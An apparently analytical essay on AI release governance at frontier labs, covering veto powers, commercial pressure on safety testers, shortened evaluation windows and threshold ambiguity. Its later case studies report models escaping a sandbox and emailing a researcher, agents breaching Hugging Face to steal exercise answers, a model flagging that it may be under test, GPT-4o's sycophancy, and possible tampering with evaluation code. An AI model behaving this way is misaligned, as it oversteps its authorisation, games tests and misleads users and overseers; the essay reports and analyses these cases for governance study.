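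Outsiders can find it hard to tell who stopped a release. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision only to the company. Executives may have agreed with their advisers, or the committee may have insisted.

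### The missing rewrite

OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version apparently had not come out by early December. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the existing framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that staff write a structured argument about the risks before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to turn such practices into rules.

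The delay matters because the 2025 version was not meant for a model like Astra. OpenAI had no models at the Critical level then and expected to update the framework before it had any. Not For Private Gain argues that the company therefore improvised Astra's safeguards when it should have taken them from a standard written in advance. Without such a standard, an adviser has less to cite when an executive asks why two more weeks are necessary.

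The advisers' role may also have become less certain. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group receives every covered model's test results. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that the determinations in its stage-by-stage safety reviews "may be reviewed" with the group. The newer wording could simply be imprecise, or it could mean that some reviews now skip the group.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI has to write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what might change that judgement. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the risks for EU purposes. To explain who approves a launch, the document refers readers to the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach.

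Not For Private Gain describes the newer document as a diluted version of the old one. The newer document applies mostly to models that OpenAI has released, and it makes outside testing optional. It is also the one OpenAI can be penalized for breaking in California. An adviser therefore has fewer promises to cite when arguing that a release would break the law than when arguing that it would break OpenAI's own policy.

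### Anthropic: two signatures, and a board that hears afterwards

Anthropic published four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and May 2026. Version 3.1 sets out most of the decision process. Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

The main document is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft, along with colleagues' criticism of it, and decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company can go ahead. Anthropic releases models more often than Risk Reports, so when a new model is much more capable than those in the last report, it publishes an update to the analysis, usually in the system card.

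Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer's job is to approve relevant training and release decisions, check major contracts against the policy, make sure the work has enough resources, and interpret unclear rules. If training and release decisions need both the officer's and the chief executive's signatures, as the text suggests, the officer can veto them. The policy doesn't cover what happens when the two disagree, or protect the officer from being replaced.

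In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is much harder to ignore or push out than a tester. But he also has far more money in the company's shares, which makes him an odd choice if the aim is to involve someone whose wealth does not depend on the launch.

The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. They receive the report and the internal criticism, so the executives can't easily hide that their own experts objected. The board and the Trust must approve a decision beforehand only when the company relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. A company in a race will often find that argument attractive, so an extra check there makes sense. But the executives who want to go ahead are also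 the first to judge whether the argument plays a major role in their case.

Since version 3.2, the Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approves the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic. The company has to get one only if a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out information that an outside expert would need. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, by which time the executives have usually made their decision. The reviewers can't stop a release, though a harsh review could embarrass Anthropic into changing course.

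Version 3.0 also changed the effect of crossing a threshold. Anthropic had previously promised to bring its own models' risks down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now treats its strictest safety standards as recommendations for the whole industry and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does promise that, if it is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Under the old policy, a tester's finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a near-automatic halt. Now that finding is one part of a broader judgement about risks and benefits. This may reduce the pressure on thresholds that Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky has described, but it gives executives more discretion.

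### How staff can report a breach

An Anthropic employee who believes the company has launched a model without the assessment its policy requires can report this anonymously or under their own name. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient is a member of the board. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation and to update the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it can't substantiate. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it has to tell the board promptly, and may tell the public. In February 2026 it added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

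An employee would probably have a good idea of what had gone wrong, because most staff can read the full Risk Report, including the parts withheld from the public. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. Staff can also request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. They could therefore learn that the company had gone ahead with a release against the group's advice, even if no one announced it.

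These channels deal with broken rules. They help Ines less if the company follows every step and still makes what she thinks is a terrible decision, since neither framework forbids an executive from disagreeing with her. State whistleblower laws give her some further protection if she goes outside the company.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes safety tests that people outside the model's development team run to inform release decisions. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 allows the general release of a model that has crossed a threshold only after a governance body accepts the safety case, a written argument that the risks are low enough. The framework names several internal councils that help review the response when a model crosses a threshold. In 2025 Google DeepMind's chief operating officer co-chaired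 one of these, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and its co-founder Shane Legg led another, the AGI Safety Council. A council can formally block a release, but its leaders are senior managers of the company seeking the release, and it is unclear who could overrule them.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with help from other departments where necessary. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more information or demands further safeguards. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 makes particular people responsible for particular risks but is vague about who approves a launch. These companies may have changed their procedures since.

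| Company | Advisory role or veto | Reporting line | Does the decider also answer for revenue? | Is an override recorded or published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advisory group recommends; board committee has a veto | Safety staff report to the vice president of research and safety; the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board | Yes, the chief executive | The group's advice is on record and staff can ask for a summary; no stated duty to publish an override |
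| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer appears to have a veto; board and Trust approve only in special cases | The policy does not name the officer's manager | The chief executive does; the officer's post is not a sales job | Board and Trust see the decision and the internal criticism; no stated duty to publish an override |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Councils approve the safety case | Councils led by senior managers | Partly | Unclear |
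| Meta (2025) | Reviewers advise; a leadership team decides | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| xAI (2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

As far as their frameworks show, none of the five companies gives the employees who run the tests a formal veto. The existing vetoes belong to directors or very senior managers.

### Would a veto equalise the pressure?

People who worry that companies ignore their testers often want to give the testers a veto, so that safety staff and product staff have equal standing. A veto would give Ines more authority, but it would also expose her to more commercial pressure.

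As an adviser with a 10% chance of changing the decision, Ines stood to lose $2,000 by backing a short delay, compared with $21,000 for Paul. With a veto, she would lose $20,000 on her shares and $5,000 in her career and gain $500 in expected recognition. Her net loss would be $24,500, slightly more than Paul's. If her result would end the product line, she would lose about $604,500, compared with $79,000 for Paul.

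A veto therefore puts Ines and Paul under roughly equal pressure over a short delay, but only because it gives her as much reason as him to hope for a clean result. If the decision is whether to stop the release altogether, she is under far more pressure than he is. This calculation also leaves out lobbying, since everyone who wants the launch now has to persuade only Ines and can keep trying until she gives in. Her shares are the easiest part of the problem to fix, because the company could pay whoever holds the veto in cash instead.

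A chief executive who can't overrule Ines's veto of a release may still be able to replace her, so the strength of her veto depends on how much it would cost to remove her. Suppose a six-week delay would cost the company $200 million, ending the product line would cost $5 billion, and firing Ines would cost $500 million because colleagues would resign and regulators would ask questions. A chief executive who thinks only about money would accept the delay but would fire her to save the product line, so her veto would fail when the problem was biggest.

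If Ines is only an adviser, the chief executive loses almost nothing by overruling her in private, and he does so in both cases. If the company had to disclose that it overruled her, and the bad publicity would cost $300 million, he would accept the delay but still overrule her on the product line. With these invented figures, a duty to publish protects the public just as well as a veto does, and Ines keeps her job. She would still face some pressure, because an executive who wants to avoid publishing a disagreement has a good reason to talk her out of it first. To prevent that, the company would have to put her view on record before the executives respond.

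None of the five frameworks clearly contains such a duty. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, and Anthropic promises to explain publicly why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. But a company could keep either promise without mentioning that its testers had disagreed.

OpenAI's board committee has a better-protected veto than Ines would have. The chief executive can't simply fire Kolter, whose seat on the nonprofit board gives him no duty to raise the share price. But most of the other directors whose support he would need in a serious dispute also sit on the for-profit board, and he knows less about the model than the people who tested it. The committee would probably work best if testers could take concerns straight to it and it had staff able to understand them. Testers would then need no veto of their own, and executives would have less to gain by pressuring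 them.

### Why executives might still be the right people to decide

A tester's job is to look for dangers. If she can veto a release, she has a reason to say no even when the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm, because she gets the blame if the model does harm and no credit for the good it does. Suppose a model would bring its users $100 million in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so on these figures the company should release it, but the tester still has a reason to block it. Someone has to weigh the benefits against the harm, and an executive who answers for both is an obvious candidate.

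Another argument for leaving the decision to the chief executive is that he stays responsible for it. If Ines has to approve every launch, he can say after an accident that the safety team cleared it. Product teams might also tell a tester less if she could use the information to stop their launch, though they already have some reason to be careful with a tester who only advises.

Anthropic also argues that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Executives can see these wider effects, but a tester who examines one model can't. The argument may be correct, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep selling. This is presumably why Anthropic requires its board and Trust to approve decisions that rely on it.

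Executives don't weigh all the benefits and harms equally, which weakens the case for letting them decide. In the example, the company might collect $50 million of the benefits as revenue, while most of the harm would fall on strangers. Even so, executives don't always choose speed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI's leaders paused training in August 2026, days after Anthropic had concluded that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to go public, so commercial pressure alone doesn't explain why they chose differently.

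Delaware left decisions with OpenAI's directors but forbade them to consider shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. This rule addresses the central problem, but it is nearly impossible to enforce. A director who thinks OpenAI needs revenue to fulfil its mission can support a hasty launch on those grounds, and may sincerely believe that he has ignored shareholders' interests.

### What the EU asks

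The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, instead divides up the responsibility. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The safety chapter describes four roles. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company handles severe risks. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not also run research or product development. An internal auditor or similar figure checks that the system works. A company that fills all four roles as described can presume it has met this part of the Code, but it may comply in another way.

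The rule for the monitoring executive is the one that affects Ines most directly. If she reports to that executive, her boss has no launch date to meet. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety looks like a poor fit for the role because the job covers both research and safety, but the company could appoint somebody else. OpenAI's Irish board fills at least part of the oversight role for EU purposes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would fit the monitoring role only if the officer did not also run research.

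Signatories also agree to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A tester without enough computing power, or a board committee without staff, may miss a danger without anyone having to overrule them. The Code does not set a minimum budget, so each company can decide what is enough.

Under the Code, companies should promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of this is that staff who assess risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge them without bias. Others are that staff feel able to challenge decisions, know how to report a concern and face no retaliation for doing so, which the company can check with anonymous surveys. The Code does not require a company to pay testers in cash or give them a veto. A signatory could therefore pay Ines largely in shares and let the chief executive overrule her, as long as it could still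 reasonably argue that she was free to report what she found.

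## Can commercial pressure change the tests and their results?

Ines's findings about a model depend on how long she has to test it, which tests she runs, which version she receives and how she interprets an unclear score. A company in a hurry can influence all four without anyone falsifying a result. If her full set of biology tests takes six weeks, she could run a two-week version, leave out the trial with human volunteers, test last month's model because the final one isn't ready, or count a borderline score as a pass. There can be respectable reasons for each of these choices.

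### How long testers get

The best-documented case of hurried testing is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that some safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure to meet a launch date that leaders had set. The Post's sources were three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Testers squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began.

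OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners", but admitted that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. A member of the testing team, also speaking anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that it wasn't the best way to do them. Three anonymous sources are not many, but both sides agree that the testing took a week, though they disagree about whether that was enough.

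Nobody in the article claimed that the hurry changed the result, and staff had expected the model to pass. The team had also held practice runs and had human evaluators ready in several cities. In April, it agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. After a bad result, OpenAI could therefore still have launched on the same date with a somewhat weaker model, so the testers had less reason to hope for a good result. The plan did not help with a strange result that might take a month to understand, and the team had warned OpenAI's advisory group that it would have little time to look at the results.

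In April 2025, the Financial Times made the broader claim that people testing OpenAI's models had days for evaluations that used to take months. Its sources were eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with the six months that testers had for GPT-4. The word "reckless" came from someone who was testing OpenAI's models at the time. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to gains from automation.

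"Months to days" is a rough comparison, because one launch can involve several kinds of testing. For GPT-4o, outside experts had about ten weeks before launch to attack successive versions and look for flaws, while the tests for catastrophic risks took one week. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect published figures like these for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and spot-checked them. Many launches have no published figure, so the examples below may not be typical.

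| Model and launch date | Outside tester | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

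These testing periods have not steadily shrunk, but all of them are short. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most severe risks and testing methods, and none of these periods is that long. Companies test for longer in-house, often throughout training, so an outside tester's three days are only part of the total.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an unusually frank account of how a short testing window can limit an evaluation. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, received one version on January 24 and another on January 26, ten days before the launch. It saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence. Apollo thought better experiments would take a long time, and it decided to give no formal assessment.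 Anthropic published that outcome and told readers not to count it as evidence either way, which is more honest than only listing Apollo among the testers. But as far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic launched the model on schedule without settling whether it would behave as well outside tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September 2026 launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was a first for an Anthropic model and that similar American organisations had access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested that it might be a single decision rather than a policy. That looks right so far, since Help Net Security lists the institute among those who tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release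 in November.

Tests can be scheduled independently of product launches. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment ran for a fixed month, from February 16 to March 16. Testers who work this way still have a deadline, but no product launch depends on it.

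### Does automation make up for the lost time?

Automated testing has improved a lot since Heidecke defended it. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran two open-ended audits in which an AI system chose what to investigate. In each round, the system sent out 20 AI agents, collected their findings and picked 20 new directions. It repeated this about 50 times, for roughly 1,000 investigations per audit. A team of people could hardly have done that many in a few days. One of the audits found that the model reliably refused plain requests to make controlled drugs but occasionally helped when the same request used molecular formulas.

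Automation speeds up only the parts of a test that a machine can run. Suppose a full evaluation takes ten weeks, six for automated tests and four for trials with human volunteers and following up odd results. If the automated part becomes 20 times faster, it takes about two days, but the evaluation still takes more than four weeks. A company that cuts the total to one week has therefore dropped most of the human part.

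Running an old test faster also doesn't help once the test is too easy for new models. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic wrote that its existing cybersecurity tests could no longer track progress. People need time to design new tests.

A less obvious problem arises when the model under test does some of the testing. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix faults "under time pressure". A model with bad aims could in principle have tampered with the tests. Anthropic considered the risk small because it had found no sign of such aims, though some of that evidence presumably came from software that the model had helped to repair. It also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. So OpenAI's reply in 2025 was partly right. Shorter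 tests can be as thorough as older, longer ones if staff use the time they save to study the results that machines can't explain, but commercial pressure gives a company a strong reason to launch earlier instead.

### Fewer tests, or a test of another version

A company can also check for fewer risks. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would stop assessing, before release, whether its models could persuade or manipulate people on a large scale (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It said it would handle those risks in other ways. According to GovAI, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations, and contains no explanation for these changes. GovAI guesses that Anthropic had come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

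Such cuts may have good scientific grounds, because testers' time is limited and some tests measure very little. But outsiders can't easily tell a good reason from a commercial one, and a company never has to explain a bad result from a test it didn't run. OpenAI, for example, had no specific test for flattery when it released an over-agreeable update to GPT-4o in April 2025. A company can still act on a risk when its framework has a gap. Within two months of publishing version 3 of its framework, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its abilities, although no threshold for hacking forced it to. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work instead.

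Testers can run the easy version of a test and skip the hard one. Some dangerous abilities show up only after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow task that a determined criminal might do. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's safety report on its o3-mini model described how the older GPT-4o did on a biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such results for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires this kind of test and that it documents its methods openly.

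In the same article, a former technical employee of OpenAI called it bad practice to test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing a checkpoint saves time because evaluation staff can work while capability staff finish the model. But if training continues for another month after the test, the released model may be able to do things that the tested one couldn't.

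An earlier version of a model can be more capable than the released one. According to thezvi, the version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic allowed for this with Opus 4.6 by testing several snapshots, including some without safety training, and combining the highest scores that any of them achieved. This is a cautious way to measure dangerous abilities, but it works less well for bad behaviour, because a late change in training might introduce a fault that no earlier version had. The UK institute later confirmed that its findings on an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 seemed to hold for the final model. METR (2026) had access to the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so companies can provide one before launch if they choose to.

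### A score near a threshold

Suppose the company's framework requires extra safeguards once a model's true score on Ines's biology test reaches 60%. The new model scores 57%, with a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points. If the errors follow a bell curve and she has no other evidence, there is a 27% chance that the model's true score is above the threshold. The safeguards would take three months to build, and Ines would have to write the memo justifying the delay. At the rate used earlier, $200 million for six weeks, the delay would cost the company about $430 million.

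She could truthfully write either that the model scored below the threshold or that she can't rule out that it has crossed it. She would need a score under about 52% to be 95% sure that the model is below the threshold, and a score over about 68% to be 95% sure that it is above. Between those scores, the company waits if the framework requires safeguards unless staff can rule out the danger, and launches if staff have to show that the danger exists.

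Suppose that releasing a model above the threshold without safeguards would do $5 billion of harm on average. A 27% chance of that is an expected harm of about $1.4 billion, far more than the delay costs, so the company ought to wait. But there is a 73% chance that the model is below the threshold and the delay Ines recommends is unnecessary. If she recommends ten such delays, her colleagues will be able to point to about seven that achieved nothing. Not many people would sign that memo, or give a good review to an employee who did.

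Pressure can also affect which results Ines double-checks. Suppose the model's true score is 62%, just over the 60% threshold. A single run has a 34% chance of scoring below the threshold. If Ines accepts a low score but repeats the test after a high one and uses the second result, the chance of ending up below the threshold rises to 57%. Both runs are genuine, and she would have a decent reason for the second, since graders do make mistakes. If she had decided beforehand to run the test twice and average the scores, the chance would have been 29%. This can happen without dishonesty, because people generally look harder for errors in results that cause them trouble.

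Real margins of error can be wider than hers. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A threshold of 10 or 50 hours would fall inside that range. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the measurement depended heavily on how it chose to detect and treat cheating by the model.

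### When a finding costs too much

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, wrote in February 2026 that he had felt this kind of pressure inside the company. Under the older versions, declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold for biological weapons or for automating AI research would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. He thought this could do the company extreme damage with little visible benefit to the public. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the company's models did not have the abilities in question and that safeguards would be strong enough in time. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

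Karnofsky was well placed to notice the pressure because he advised on the policy and reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer. He had also been pushing for about a year to change the policy, so he had a reason to emphasize its faults. But a company is unlikely to invent a story about pressure on its own safety findings, and GovAI lists the same perverse incentive among Anthropic's official reasons for the change. His account is good evidence that the pressure existed, but much weaker evidence that nobody gave in to it, because people often don't notice when their judgement has been swayed.

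If crossing a threshold triggers an automatic halt, Ines has something close to a veto, so she stands to lose about ten times as much on her shares as she would as an adviser. Her colleagues' jobs and bonuses would also depend on how she reads a score. Even a tester who doesn't care about money might hesitate to trigger a halt if she believes, as Karnofsky did, that a halt by one company would achieve little while others carried on.

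Commercial pressure seems to distort test results less when the consequences for the company are smaller. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping with certain weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company had therefore accepted an inconvenient finding while the facts were unclear. The required work was difficult but possible, and Anthropic could keep selling the model. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making many busy teams cooperate on protections against misuse that they would otherwise have neglected. The next level of protection would have required defending the company's models against government-backed hackers, which he thought impossible in the time available without a pause that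 might last years.

Even strong commercial pressure doesn't always stop companies from announcing findings that cost them sales. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Another way to reduce this pressure is to do the work that a worrying result would require, whatever the result. Anthropic had chosen scores in advance as a simple way to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, which was then the ability to fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores, so Anthropic turned to staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None thought that the model could do this with current or near-future tools, though some felt that it could with sufficiently powerful ones. Employees of a company that wants to launch a model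 are not ideal judges of it. But Anthropic had already promised to write the kind of sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. A "no" from the survey therefore spared the company much less work than it would have otherwise. The report came out five days after the launch.

### What version 3 gave up

Version 3 removed most of the penalty for a bad conclusion by dropping the implied promise to pause. Karnofsky expected this to make honest Risk Reports easier to write. He also thought that public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews would still push staff to meet the company's published but nonbinding safety goals. Safety employees would then have some career incentive to do the work, which commercial pressure rarely gives them.

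An early sign supports him. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests. This was unwelcome news to publish a few months before a stock market listing. A critic could reply that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 anyway, and that the finding was easy to publish because so little followed from it.

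Thezvi makes roughly this complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Many people worried about AI had accepted Anthropic's rapid progress because the company had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Without that promise, he argues, outsiders can only decide whether to trust the company's leaders. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes at length, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but that it should answer for breaking a promise it had benefited from. Thezvi gives the company credit for admitting the change before a model forced it to.

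How much the public lost depends on whether Anthropic would ever have stopped. If it wouldn't have, version 3 removed only a false reassurance, and the reports may now be more candid. GovAI's reviewers lean this way. They disliked the change at first, largely because breaking a pause commitment would have brought public scrutiny and a Risk Report probably won't. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because the old policy had an escape clause for cases where rivals were less careful, and they ended up more positive. If there was even a modest chance of a halt, the public lost more, because the threat of one also gave the company a reason to build safeguards early. Karnofsky's own example of the protections against misuse suggests that a threat can work when people believe they can meet its terms.

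People still argue about thresholds, even though the stakes are lower. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold for automating AI research if it could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated versions of that threshold and the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold, but thezvi objected that nobody could be confident of this after reading METR's figures. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, though thezvi considers it reasonably close in ability to Mythos 5.2.

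It isn't obvious which answer would have been better for Anthropic commercially. It released Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, and a declaration that its models had begun to automate AI research might have alarmed regulators and excited investors. As with Ines's 57%, the estimate in this dispute has too wide a range to settle the matter. If Anthropic stated beforehand what speed-up would count as crossing the threshold, and how sure its staff had to be, outsiders could at least check whether it had followed its own rule when interpreting the evidence.

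## What has happened when test results got in the way of a launch?

Between April 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide at least four times what to do with a model that had worried its testers or done badly on a safety test. OpenAI released the first of these models anyway and withdrew it within days.

### The update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company acknowledged that this could harm users' mental health.

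Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI hadn't specifically asked the testers to look for flattery.

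OpenAI calls these testers experienced model designers, so they weren't necessarily safety staff. It describes their concerns as "subjective flags", which sounds weaker than a request to delay. OpenAI says it launched because of the positive signals from users, but doesn't say who made the decision.

OpenAI did not delay the launch. It watched the model for two days afterward, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the old version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to the new version. The company later said launching had been "the wrong call".

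OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor. GPT-4o was already on sale and this was one in a series of updates, so another week of testing would probably have done the business little harm. If commercial pressure played a part, it did so through the evidence OpenAI used to judge the update. Ratings and usage measure whether customers like a product, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, which probably made the model more agreeable. Users' preference for agreement could therefore have caused the fault and then helped the model pass its tests.

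A rough calculation shows how misleading a good A/B test result can be. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault that makes the model flatter users. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. The A/B test looks good for 90% of the sound updates, but also for 80% of the faulty ones, because users enjoy the flattery. If the testers are uneasy and the A/B test looks good, there is a 23% chance that the update is faulty. A manager who assumes that the A/B test would look good for only 20% of faulty updates would put the chance at 7%, and would probably launch.

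Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, said OpenAI's biggest miss was going with its automated and A/B test results over its testers' impressions. That seems right, although the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. On the invented figures, three-quarters of the updates with this mix of results would be fine, so a company that held them all back would give its product staff good reason to be annoyed.

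The testers had little formal support. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. Researchers were already studying users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over deception, unreliability and similar faults, even when the evidence was hard to quantify and users seemed happy.

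### A model for selected customers

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for a general release. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Mythos had also escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during safety testing. Fortune (2026) reports that it gained unauthorised internet access and emailed a researcher about a task.

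Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners, who used it under a programme called Project Glasswing. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic's safety staff had to fight for the restriction. On June 9, about two months later, the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

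Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model, though it could still sell older ones. Publicity may have made up for some of that loss, since companies that buy security software notice when a model is too dangerous to sell. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that Mythos's capabilities had also prompted regulatory scrutiny and that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on the model on September 3.

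A tester can more easily ask for a restricted release than for a halt. Some customers get the model, the company learns how it behaves in real use, and the staff who build safeguards get time to finish them. A restricted release also gives executives an alternative to dismissing the test result.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That July, an accident during OpenAI's own testing made it harder for the company to dismiss such results. OpenAI was running models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, without the safeguards it puts on the versions it sells. The models used a large amount of computing power to look for a way onto the internet and found one through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which OpenAI hosted internally. Fortune reports that they then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the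 exercises. Hundreds of agents took part, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation afterwards. OpenAI's board committee on safety and security oversaw a review. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the attack, and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

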